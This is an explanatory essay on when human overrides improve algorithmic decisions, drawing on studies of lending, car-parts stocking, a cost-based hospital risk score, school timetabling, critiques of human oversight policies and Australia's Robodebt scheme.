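Evaluators can improve on an algorithm's decisions only if they override it sparingly. Suppose an algorithm gets 90 of 100 applications right, and every mistake is equally harmful. An evaluator who overrode only the 10 mistakes would make every decision correct. One who overrode 30 recommendations would correct at most 10 mistakes and introduce at least 20. With more than 20 overrides, the lender would be worse off than if it had always followed the algorithm, even if the evaluator caught all 10 mistakes. In general, overrides make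 decisions worse overall once they number more than twice the algorithm's mistakes.

Evaluators therefore needed some way to tell which recommendations to doubt. Wang and colleagues found that evaluators disagreed more when their approach differed from the algorithm's, but this did not improve the results. Evaluators also disagreed more when the factors that the algorithm highlighted did not fit together ("self-contradiction"), and in these cases they were more often right to disagree. In an imaginary example, the algorithm recommends refusing a loan but lists a steady job and low debts among its main reasons. According to ASU News, showing evaluators the algorithm's rationale did not make them disagree much more overall, but it made their overrides more selective.

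An evaluator who spots a contradiction may know nothing about the applicant that the tool lacks. The benefit here comes from checking the tool's work, not from adding private information, and it needs different support. A bank should give staff time to talk to applicants if it wants their private information, and show them the tool's reasons if it wants the tool checked. Without such a cue, people may give a machine's advice the same weight whether or not they know anything useful, a habit that the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* calls naive advice weighting.

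### Why car-parts merchants lost money in one experiment and made it in another

Two experiments in American car-parts retailing led to opposite conclusions about merchants, the head-office buyers who decide which parts a chain's stores will stock. A store can hold only a small fraction of all car parts, and a customer whose car won't start will go elsewhere if the store doesn't have the part.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) measured how merchants' overrides of software affected profit at a car parts retailer. The software forecast demand for each part at each store, using data such as local car registrations and weather, and flagged poor sellers for removal. Merchants rejected more than half of these flags and kept the parts in stock, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can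 Humans Excel?* For each part, the retailer then followed the software instead of the merchants in a random 15% of stores. Over 12 months, the merchants' overrides reduced profit by 5.77%.

Overrides raised profit by more than 23% on parts new to the market (the growth stage) but lowered it on mature and declining parts, which made up most of the range. New parts have little sales history for software to learn from. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets parts through a dealership, so an independent retailer doesn't see the early demand. The manufacturers that supply dealerships see that demand, and merchants told the researchers they often swapped such information with suppliers.

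In the second experiment, merchants could change the forecast but not the stocking decision. An inventory algorithm calculated stock levels from their adjusted forecasts. Profit was 4.92% higher than when the algorithm used its own forecasts (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*).

| | Removal experiment (2020) | Forecast experiment (2025) |
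|---|---|---|
| What merchants could change | The final decision, by rejecting a flag | The demand forecast, from which an algorithm set the stock |
| Parts covered | Poor sellers that the software had flagged | 17,476 parts, 3% of them in the growth stage |
| How often merchants intervened | More than half of the flags | 72% to 82% of parts in the subgroups with published figures |
| Average effect on profit | Down 5.77% | Up 4.92% |
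| Where merchants helped most | Growth-stage parts | Growth-stage parts, high earners and parts from large suppliers |
| Where they did harm | Mature and declining parts | Some low earners |

The age of the parts explains a lot within each experiment, but it can't explain why the experiments found opposite effects. Only 3% of the parts in the forecast experiment were in the growth stage, and merchants also raised profit on high-earning established parts.

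How much a part earned is a better candidate. In their web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues rank parts by gross margin, here the total each part earned in the previous year. The top fifth accounted for 97% of the gain from merchants' adjustments, while parts between the 10th and 40th percentiles made less money when merchants intervened. Merchants had more reason to be careful with high earners. The removal experiment covered only parts the software had already marked as underperforming, so the retailer was probably asking merchants about the kind of product where they add the least value.

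Merchants in the removal experiment could also err in only one direction, because the software proposed removing a part and an override always meant keeping it. If merchants are reluctant to give up stock, their overrides would repeatedly cost money. By contrast, merchants could adjust forecasts up or down, and their changes nearly cancelled out on average.

Moving the merchants' intervention from the final decision to the forecast could also matter. Suppose an algorithm stocks a part wherever forecast sales are at least one a year, and the forecast for one store is 0.8. A slightly optimistic merchant raises the forecast by 15%, to 0.92, and the store still doesn't stock the part. With a veto, the same merchant would keep the part on the shelf. By adjusting the forecast, merchants can express a small doubt as a small change, and the algorithm still weighs the costs. In the forecast experiment,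 the average change was between 12% and 17% in the subgroups with published figures.

The earnings explanation has the most direct support, because the forecast experiment measured profit at each level of earnings. The other two explanations are inferences. No experiment has varied one of these features while holding the others fixed, and the software and the merchants may also have improved between the two studies.

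#### How much of the merchants' adjustments was knowledge

Kesavan and colleagues also work out when a person's changes make a forecast more accurate. Let ε be the algorithm's error, its forecast minus true demand, and let η be the merchant's change. The adjusted forecast is then wrong by ε + η. Leaving aside any constant bias, which was small here, the merchant's changes alter the variance of the error by

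Var(η) + 2 × Cov(ε, η).

The first term, Var(η), is always positive because any adjustment adds variation. The second, 2 × Cov(ε, η), is negative if merchants tend to raise forecasts that are too low and cut those that are too high. Adjustments therefore help only if Cov(ε, η) is below −½ × Var(η). In the experiment, Var(η) was 2,361 and Cov(ε, η) was −2,065, so the variance fell by about 1,768.

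Dividing 2,065 by 2,361 gives 0.87, which means roughly that when merchants raised a forecast by 10 units, demand was 8.7 units above the algorithm's figure. Following a person's changes in full makes a forecast more accurate when this ratio is above one half. For the loan officer in the previous section's example, whose mood affected her estimates, it was 0.26. Large adjustments have the most influence on the ratio, so the merchants' small changes may have been much less informative.

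Staff can increase profit without making forecasts more accurate on average. On established parts, merchants left average accuracy almost unchanged because they improved the forecasts for high-earning parts and, if anything, worsened those for low-earning ones. The improvements mattered more financially, since the top fifth of parts brought in more than four-fifths of the gross margin. A manager who judged these merchants by forecast accuracy alone would have concluded that they added nothing on these parts.

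#### A third study in the same trade

A study of stocking decisions at a car-parts retailer, summarised by its researchers Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, is less favourable to managers. Managers overrode 48% of the model's recommendations in one product category. The researchers estimated that 38% of all decisions were overrides that managers probably should not have made, or about four in five overrides. Managers' judgement was more useful for new parts, as in the two experiments, and where demand was volatile.

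Some of the mistakes had little to do with prediction, because managers were using their discretion to keep independent store owners happy. The retailer supplied these stores as well as its own, and their owners worried about cash and suspected that the model was a way of selling them more stock. When managers overrode the model, they reduced the stock 7% of the time for company stores and 37% of the time for independent ones, where they often removed parts that would probably have sold.

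### Whether a better algorithm would remove the advantage

People may have won some of these contests only because the software was poor, and in Peru that is largely true. The software assigned cases at random, ignoring skill, although the agency's records listed each analyst's years of experience. A simple rule that sent complex cases to experienced analysts would have copied the one pattern that the researchers could find in the managers' choices. The rule would still have missed what managers knew about analysts' writing or reliability, but the experiment can't show how much that knowledge helped.

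The objection is weaker in Senegal, where Bachas and colleagues estimated that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately. They suggest that the data were too limited and the task too complex for a larger gain. Selective labels make such estimates less reliable, though, because a model trained on past audits may overlook types of evasion that those audits rarely covered.

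The loan experiment is the hardest for a sceptic to dismiss, because people improved on an algorithm that was already very good. But a better algorithm would leave them less to correct. In the earlier example, where the algorithm made 10 mistakes in 100, overrides could help only up to a limit of 20. If it made 2 mistakes in 100, the limit would be 4. If an organisation upgrades its tool and staff keep overriding it as often as before, their overrides could therefore start to make decisions worse.

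A better model can't make up for the lack of sales history for new car parts. But the retailer could record what merchants hear from suppliers and add it to the model's inputs. The forecast experiment did something close to this by using the merchant's number as an input to the algorithm. Since this kind of private information can be written down, it supports letting merchants contribute to the decision, but not necessarily letting them make the final one.

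Most of these tools are also old for this field. The Senegal audits date from 2018 to 2020, the Peruvian software dates from 2023, and the lending and forecast experiments appeared in a journal issue that closed to submissions in December 2022. Current software can read drafts, emails and interview notes, so it might pick up some of what only a manager used to know, but none of these experiments tested that.

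More recent evidence from small-business lending shows that what people learn in person is still useful. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a lender whose loan officers decide after seeing an AI model's recommendation. Officers added more profit beyond the recommendations when they collected and used more "soft" information, which is hard to put into numbers. They added less when they were tired, distrusted the algorithm or had interests that differed from the lender's.

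## The case for redesigning goals, data and work around the model

Limits on overrides and protections for discretion both apply when somebody accepts or rejects a recommendation. By then, managers have already chosen what the tool predicts, which data it uses and what staff can do with the result. Supporters of redesign think these earlier choices matter more. If a score measures the wrong thing, following it does harm, and a good override corrects only one case. Even an accurate sales forecast is no use to a shop that gets the same delivery every morning whatever the forecast.

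### Saying what the organisation wants

Luca, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Algorithms Need Managers, Too*, blame many failures on the goals managers set rather than on faults in the software. They call algorithms literal because software optimises only the quantity its developers specify. Social media sites, for example, wanted to show people appealing content, so they had their software pick whatever users clicked on most. Clicks are a fair sign of interest, but the sites filled with superficial and offensive material that hurt their reputations.

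The article also calls algorithms black boxes because they can predict which job applicants will succeed without revealing which qualities matter. This criticism is a little out of date. In the lending experiment described in the previous section, evaluators who could see the algorithm's rationale were better at choosing when to override it.

Much of the advice concerns "soft goals", the aims that people usually leave unspoken, such as fairness or a good reputation. One of the researchers helped a West Coast city choose which restaurants to inspect. When the team asked officials for concerns, one said, after an awkward silence, that crowded neighbourhoods tended to have more violations and also more poor and minority residents. She didn't want the algorithm to single them out, so the team capped the number of inspections in each area. Inspectors will sometimes pass over a likely offender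 and visit a cleaner restaurant elsewhere because of the cap, but the city chose to accept that tradeoff.

Luca and colleagues also warn that data tend to describe short-term outcomes. A consumer goods company used an algorithm to forecast which Chinese products would sell best in the United States. Sales were excellent, but customers then began returning the products. If one product sold 1,000 units with 30% returned and another sold 800 with 5% returned, the first would have higher sales, but customers would keep 700 of the first and 760 of the second. The company later forecast how much people would enjoy and keep its products, and returns fell sharply.

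They advise looking for many different kinds of data about each case, not just more cases. The article's example is Boston, where an algorithm that used online restaurant reviews reportedly let the city find as many violations as usual with 40% fewer inspectors. A later Boston pilot by Glaeser and colleagues, who included Luca, weakens this example because a plain average of past violations did about as well.

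### A health score that predicted spending

The best evidence that the choice of target matters comes from American hospitals. Health systems offer patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places in these programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to rank patients. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, scores and objective of one widely used tool, along with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

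The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. The tool used insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient would cost the following year. It predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059.

But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, work and childcare problems that keep poorer people from getting care, lower trust in the health system,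 and discrimination by doctors.

A simplified example shows why better predictions of cost would not have helped. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per condition on patients in one group and $1,600 on those in another. A patient in the first group with four conditions and a patient in the second with five would both cost $8,000 a year. A model that predicted cost perfectly would give them the same score, even though the second patient is sicker.

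To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target, and compared the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

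| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model that predicted chronic conditions selected nearly twice as large a share of Black patients as the one that predicted total costs, although all three models would have looked reasonable by the usual measures of accuracy.

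#### What the doctors' discretion added

This hospital also gave doctors discretion. They received a prompt about every patient whose score was above the 55th percentile, with further information from the patient's records, and considered whether to enrol the patient. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled people at random within each band of scores, at the same rates, the figure would have been 18.3%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the actual result. If it had enrolled the same number of people but chosen those with the worst predicted health, the figure would have been 29.2%.

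The doctors' choices did little to select sicker patients either. The patients they enrolled had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4% under random choice within score bands and 7.6% under the health-based rule. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because enrolment also depended on eligibility rules and other factors that the simulations ignored. Still, a different override policy probably could not have closed such a large gap while the doctors continued to work from a ranking by cost.

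Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost target with an index that combined cost and health, while keeping the rest of the method, cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

This improved the scores, but the study did not measure whether patients became healthier. Choosing patients by predicted illness also assumes that the sickest benefit most from extra care. The eBay case in *Algorithms Need Managers, Too* shows how such an assumption can fail. The company's Google adverts went to people who were likely to shop at eBay, and those people did buy more. When eBay randomly chose who saw the adverts, it found that most of the adverts were useless, because the people who saw them would have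 shopped there anyway. A hospital could make the same mistake by giving places to patients whom the programme can't help.

A poor target also changes which data a model should use. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a 2024 follow-up to the hospital case, examines how the choice of inputs affects which patients a model selects. If people who live far from a clinic spend less on care, adding distance to the model will improve its predictions of cost but push some sick people further down the list. The advice to gather a wide range of data therefore holds only once the target is right.

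### When several decisions have to change together

In their 2022 book *Power and Prediction*, the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that organisations benefit most from predictive tools when they change linked decisions together across the organisation. An organisation that can't predict something usually adopts a fixed rule, and other departments build their routines around it. When a good forecast replaces the rule, the decision varies from day to day, which disrupts those routines.

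Suppose a shop buys loaves at $1 and sells them at $2. Half of its days are quiet, with 60 customers who each want a loaf, and half are busy, with 140. The shop can't tell which is coming, so it takes 100 loaves every day. The bakery's van brings exactly that many, and the staff can serve at most 100 people. The shop makes $20 on a quiet day and $100 on a busy one, an average of $60. Then it acquires a perfect forecast:

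- If nothing else changes, the van still brings 100 loaves and the average profit stays at $60.
- If the bakery agrees to vary the load, the shop stops wasting bread on quiet days and the average rises to $80.
- If the shop also brings in more staff on busy days, it can sell 140 loaves and the average reaches $100.
- If it changes the staffing but not the deliveries, the average stays at $60.

Now suppose that flexible deliveries cost $25 a day and flexible staffing costs $10. On its own, the first change loses $5 a day and the second loses $10, so managers who assessed them separately would reject both, even though making both changes would gain $5 a day. Somebody has to have authority over both decisions to see this, which is one reason a tool that a single department buys may disappoint.

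Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran looked for this pattern in *The Power of Prediction* (2021), using a US Census Bureau survey of more than 30,000 American manufacturing plants. Plants that used predictive analytics were more productive than similar plants, but only if they also had a large stock of information technology, educated workers, or production designed for an efficient flow. The timing of the gains suggests that the analytics helped cause them. But plants weren't randomly assigned these complements, and well-run plants may simply have more of everything. A plant may also already have the technology or educated workers, so the result doesn't show that plants must reorganise. In *Reskilling the Workforce for AI*, Tambe (2025) considers another complement: experts in a firm's own field who know enough about algorithms to work with them.

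The same argument has become prominent in discussions of newer AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society more than its capabilities will. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials will still take years. They complain that many people stop at such a bottleneck instead of asking whether trials could be faster. Their essay announces a new research organisation and sets out its founders' outlook, so its argument is better read as a claim to test than as a finding.

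Recent reports from businesses fit the claim. Executives told Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, that a few tiny teams in almost every company have become ten to a hundred times more productive within a year, without a boom in the company as a whole. He attributes this to today's AI serving one person at a time, so that a firm of 10,000 people has 10,000 private accounts. Executives also told Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, that most companies have given workers AI tools but haven't worked out what to do next. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its Claude models. Interviewees often said that the most valuable uses involved reorganising roles and workplaces. These are all accounts from people inside the firms, and Anthropic sells the product its interviewees use. The reports also concern general-purpose AI, which can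 draft, code and plan as well as predict, so its effects on work may be wider than those of a risk score.

### Finding out what the goals are

People can't follow the advice to state every goal if they don't yet know all their goals. School officials in San Francisco discovered some of theirs by looking at timetables. Their software was an optimiser, which searches for a good arrangement instead of predicting an outcome, but managers still had to decide what it should optimise for.

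The project followed a failure in Boston. Arthur Delarue, one of the researchers, had helped design bus routes that took 50 of the city's school buses off the road, according to UVA Darden, the business school where he now teaches. The next task was to choose new school start times so that teenagers could sleep later. The Boston School Committee approved the new timetable unanimously, but parents, community groups and city councillors objected, and two weeks later the district shelved it. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), a paper on AI agents for this kind of problem, says the plan failed because the people it affected felt excluded.

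San Francisco asked for help in December 2020, when a new state law required later starts. Lian, Delarue and Martin (2025), in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, describe a different way of working:

1. The researchers replaced Boston's detailed calculation of bus costs with a simpler approximation. The software could then produce a timetable in tens of seconds rather than 30 minutes.
2. They narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand timetables that were good enough on cost, without looking for a single best one.
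3. They built a spreadsheet in which officials ticked boxes for the constraints they cared about and saw the best timetables that remained.
4. Officials looked at the results, noticed what they disliked or wanted, and changed the boxes.

A parent or official may not know how much she values an 8:30 start until she sees what it does to other schools. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* calls this "objective discovery". The timetable that San Francisco chose for its 133 schools has three start times and saves nearly $5.5 million a year on transport. It also lines up the end of the day at many neighbouring elementary schools so that teachers can train together, a benefit unrelated to buses or teenagers' sleep.

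Lian and colleagues argue that reducing the time officials and researchers spend waiting for each other matters more than making either group faster. If officials need to see 40 timetables before they can agree, and each request takes researchers three days to set up and a computer 30 minutes to run, officials wait about 120 days for the setup and 20 hours for the computing. A tool that officials can run themselves would save most of the 120 days, whereas an instant algorithm would save only the 20 hours.

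The project succeeded, but its success with families was more modest than the savings suggest. *Surprise?*, a student research poster from Georgia Tech, reports that families' average satisfaction with the new times was 3.26 out of 5, where 3 is neutral. Pacific Islander families averaged 3.68, and African American families averaged 2.98. The interactive tool may not explain the contrast with Boston, because San Francisco had a legal deadline and its schools were teaching online when officials chose the timetable, so families were about to start new routines anyway.

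### What would count against redesign

San Francisco's schools are also an awkward case for supporters of redesign. In 2011 the district introduced an algorithm to assign students to schools, hoping for diverse classrooms and fairer access. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) reports that by 2018 the school board had voted to replace the system, because families were unhappy and it was not meeting those goals. The algorithm relied on families' preferences, which were segregated by race and income. A supporter of redesign could argue, perhaps correctly, that the district built the system around the wrong thing. But no result could count against the case for redesign if its supporters treat failures without redesign as evidence for it and blame any later failures on the wrong kind of redesign.

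The claim about targets is easier to test. A hospital, bank or employer can train one model on its current target and another on a measure closer to what it wants, then compare the people each model ranks highest. If 98 of the top 100 are the same, the choice of target hardly matters, and the organisation should look for the cause of its problem elsewhere. Obermeyer and colleagues ran essentially this test and found that the lists differed a great deal.

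Testing whether work must change along with the tool takes four groups: one with neither the tool nor the new arrangements, one with the tool only, one with the new arrangements only, and one with both. The extra gain from combining them is

(both − arrangements only) − (tool only − neither).

In the shop example, this is (100 − 60) − (60 − 60) = 40, so the whole benefit of the forecast depends on the other changes. A result near zero would mean that the tool works just as well in an unchanged organisation. If the new arrangements worked as well without the tool as with it, the organisation would not need the software.

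A field experiment by Krakowski and colleagues (2025), which the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises, comes close to such a test. A multinational drug company gave its sales force an AI tool and varied the work procedures, decision-making authority, training and incentives around it. Salespeople did better when these suited their individual style of thinking. Without this tailoring, the AI could leave them worse off than before, because roles became confused and some people didn't use the tool. The result supports the idea that these arrangements matter, but it also suggests that a single new process won't suit everybody.

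Other evidence suggests that some tools can bring good returns with little reorganisation. Ludwig and colleagues estimated the returns from algorithms that help with bail decisions, medical testing, workplace safety inspections and the choice of college courses, and concluded that all four would save the government more than they cost. For bail in New York City, they assumed that judges would achieve only a quarter of the algorithm's potential benefit, and still estimated that the city would avoid about 1,000 jail stays a year and save roughly $34.5 million without changing its judges or the law.

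These savings are projections, and the New York figure depends on guesses about how judges will respond. If the projections prove accurate, they are strong evidence against the claim that cheap predictive tools need system-wide change to be worthwhile. Ludwig and colleagues considered only algorithms that were already well aligned with policymakers' objectives, so their results give no reason to choose the target less carefully.

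In Harvard Business Review's *On AI, Analytics, and the New Machine Age*, Davenport and Ronanki also report that the most ambitious of 152 corporate AI projects were less likely to succeed than those that improved existing processes. The MD Anderson Cancer Center spent more than $62 million on a system to recommend cancer treatments and put it on hold in 2017 without having used it on a patient. Meanwhile, its IT staff had promising results with less ambitious tools, including one that identified patients who needed help paying their bills. The technology in these projects is now old, and small projects have easier goals to meet, so this doesn't show that ambitious projects are a bad choice today. But a manager can change a model's target without reorganising the workplace, and should probably try that first.

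## The case that human oversight often fails as a safeguard

At the hospital that ranked patients by predicted cost, doctors decided whom to enrol for extra help, but their choices did little to correct the ranking. The hospital could truthfully have told a worried patient that a doctor had the final say, but she would have learned almost nothing about whether the system was fair.

Critics of human oversight argue that a reviewer who rarely catches errors can be worse than no reviewer, because her presence persuades courts, politicians and the public to accept a tool they would otherwise have rejected. She is also a convenient person to blame when the tool fails.

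### What oversight policies expect of people

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world and found three main approaches:

- Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, so a person has to take part.
- Some stress that staff have discretion and may override the tool.
- Some require "meaningful" oversight, for example by reviewers who understand the tool and have the authority to overrule it.

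An agency can get round a rule against solely automated decisions by having an employee click "approve" on every recommendation. Discretion lets staff correct the tool, but it also lets them make good recommendations worse, as most of the bail judges described earlier did. Meaningful oversight sounds better, but Green finds little evidence that agencies know how to achieve it. Policies often rely on explanations of the tool's output, which in experiments have often failed to help people spot errors and have sometimes made them trust bad advice more. Workload adds to the problem. Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers are often on a tight schedule with many cases to review, according to Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*

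Governments often adopt algorithms because they think officials are inconsistent or biased, yet their oversight policies rely on the same officials to notice when the algorithm is wrong.

Like the loan evaluator in the earlier example who overrode too often, reviewers can catch a good share of errors and still do harm. Suppose a tool decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. Reviewers catch 20 of the 50, which sounds respectable, but they also reverse 4% of the 950 correct decisions, or 38. The number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 68. More generally, let e be the tool's error rate, c the share of its errors that reviewers correct and r the share of its correct decisions that they spoil. Review reduces the number of errors only if

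c × e > r × (1 − e).

If an algorithm is wrong in 5% of cases, human review reduces the total number of errors only when reviewers are more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. An agency might accept more errors in total if the mistakes reviewers catch are much more harmful than the ones they add, but it would first have to know how many of each there are. Most of the policies Green surveyed were written on the assumption that review helps.

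His second criticism is that oversight makes faulty tools look legitimate. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing, although its developer kept the formula secret. The court relied partly on judges' freedom to weigh the score against other information. If judges can't tell a good score from a bad one, that freedom is a weak reason to allow a secret formula. Oversight also shifts responsibility from the company that built the tool and the officials who bought it to the person who used it.

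Green therefore wants to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the tool only after approval. An agency that wanted caseworkers to check fraud alerts, for example, would have to show beforehand that caseworkers can identify the false ones.

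A drawback of Green's proposal is that the existing process continues while the agency gathers evidence, and nobody demands the same proof from the officials already making the decisions. In the bail study, most of those officials did worse than a simple points system. Some of Green's evidence also comes from online experiments with members of the public, who may not behave like trained caseworkers. Neither objection defeats his central demand, because if trained staff do better, an agency should be able to show it.

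### Who takes the blame

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can take the moral and legal blame for an accident even if she had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it, because workers had left a valve closed after a routine test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room was linked to that valve. The operators also had no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generator, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water,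 they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. But designers had not given them the readings they needed, and managers had ignored the filter problems that started the accident and cut corners on valve tests. The *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Someone who blamed only the operators would have replaced them without fixing the control room.

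Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. When Elish wrote, the driver was facing possible criminal charges. Prosecutors later decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, because she had been looking at her phone, but people are bad at monitoring a machine that almost never requires them to intervene, and Uber had given her that job.

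These cases show that the operator can get the blame, but Elish chose them to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often this happens. They also concern physical machines, where investigators of a crash have an obvious moment and person to examine. A benefits office, by contrast, may make thousands of bad decisions before anyone outside notices.

### Predictions that may not justify a decision

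In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make a more radical criticism. They object to using machine learning to predict people's futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples of such systems and examined eight closely, including tools for bail, hiring, lending, child welfare and life insurance. They conclude that every such system should be presumed illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids seven common flaws.

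The hospital score that predicted costs has one of these flaws, a poor proxy target. Another arises when a tool's data come from places unlike the one where it is used. The Public Safety Assessment, the bail tool mentioned earlier, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data. A score that meant a 10% risk in the original data might mean about 1% locally, and courts that kept the original threshold would jail too many people.

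A judge who reviewed these scores one at a time would have trouble noticing that "high risk" means something different in her county. Because of selective labels, she also can't see what the people she jails would have done if released. Finding the fault requires comparing scores with outcomes across many cases.

Other outcomes are hard to predict. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to one who doesn't, so random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5. An outside study in 2021 measured 0.63. Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

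Wang, Kapoor and colleagues also argue that giving people a proper way to challenge decisions uses up the savings that made the tool attractive. The lender Upstart says software fully automates over 70% of its loans, and the life insurance tool Velogica is advertised as needing human underwriting for fewer than 5% of applications. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 cases a year and each takes an hour by hand. If a reviewer spends three minutes on each recommendation, the work falls from 10,000 hours to 500, a saving of 95%. If a careful check takes 40 minutes, the work falls only to about 6,700 hours, so the agency can't honestly promise both careful review and the 95% saving.

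Most of these flaws affect human decisions too. A loan officer also predicts whether a borrower will repay, may treat groups differently and can be hard to challenge. A presumption against predictive tools, but not against the officials they would replace, could therefore protect a worse process, and the evidence on bail suggests that it sometimes would. The seven flaws are more useful as a checklist. *AI cannot predict the future*, a summary of the argument, describes a rubric of 27 questions that campaigners can ask an agency and developers can ask themselves.

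The four researchers later wrote *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* as part of a larger group. The paper treats introducing such a tool as a change of policy. An agency taking this approach would ask whether people are better off after the change, and accurate prediction would be only part of the answer.

### Robodebt: a fixed rule that nobody stopped

The Australian scheme known as "Robodebt" used coded rules, not predictions, to recover supposed welfare overpayments. The public inquiry found that the system was "extremely rigid" and would keep applying its rules until somebody changed them, as quoted in iTnews's *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

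The software compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records. If a person had not explained a difference, the agency calculated some debts by averaging, according to Services Australia, which now runs these payments. It spread the income in the tax record evenly over the period and treated the result as the person's fortnightly earnings. But welfare payments depended on what people actually earned each fortnight.

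Suppose a woman earns $2,600 a fortnight for 10 fortnights, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other 16 fortnights of the year. In a simplified version of the rules, the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. She earns nothing while on benefits, so she is entitled to all of the $8,000 she receives. Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. At that income she would be entitled to only $50 a fortnight, or $800 over the 16 fortnights. The software would therefore calculate a debt of $7,200, although she owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, but people on welfare often have casual jobs or work for part of the year.

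Staff had little chance to catch this. The designers had automated an existing process and removed human checks to raise as many debts in a week as the department usually raised in a year, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. Recipients had to disprove the debt with old payslips and bank statements. Community Legal Centres Australia, in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, describes letters that did not explain how a debt had arisen and, for some periods, gave no phone number. The department hired short-term workers to handle the resulting enquiries, but they lacked the expertise to resolve them.

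People with the right expertise objected. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* recounts that in January and February 2015 the Department of Social Services told the department developing the scheme that it would need a change in the law. In February, the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned the possible need for legislation. The inquiry later found that the proposal that went to Cabinet was misleading, and the scheme began without the change. From 2017, a member of the country's administrative appeals tribunal ruled several times that averaging alone could not establish a debt, but the government continued the practice without appealing.

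The Australian government stopped using income averaging in November 2019, shortly before conceding a test case in the Federal Court. By then it had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, concluded in 2023 that averaging was neither accurate nor lawful.

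The Robodebt inquiry called the removal of human intervention a key factor, and a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the inquiry's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". Robodebt is therefore partly evidence for human review, but the kind of review matters. An employee who saw only the averaged figure and had 200 cases to approve by Friday would have approved the debt. A reviewer with the time and authority to get payslips from an employer could have found out whether the debt was real, but would have corrected only their own cases while the rule went on producing false debts for everyone else.

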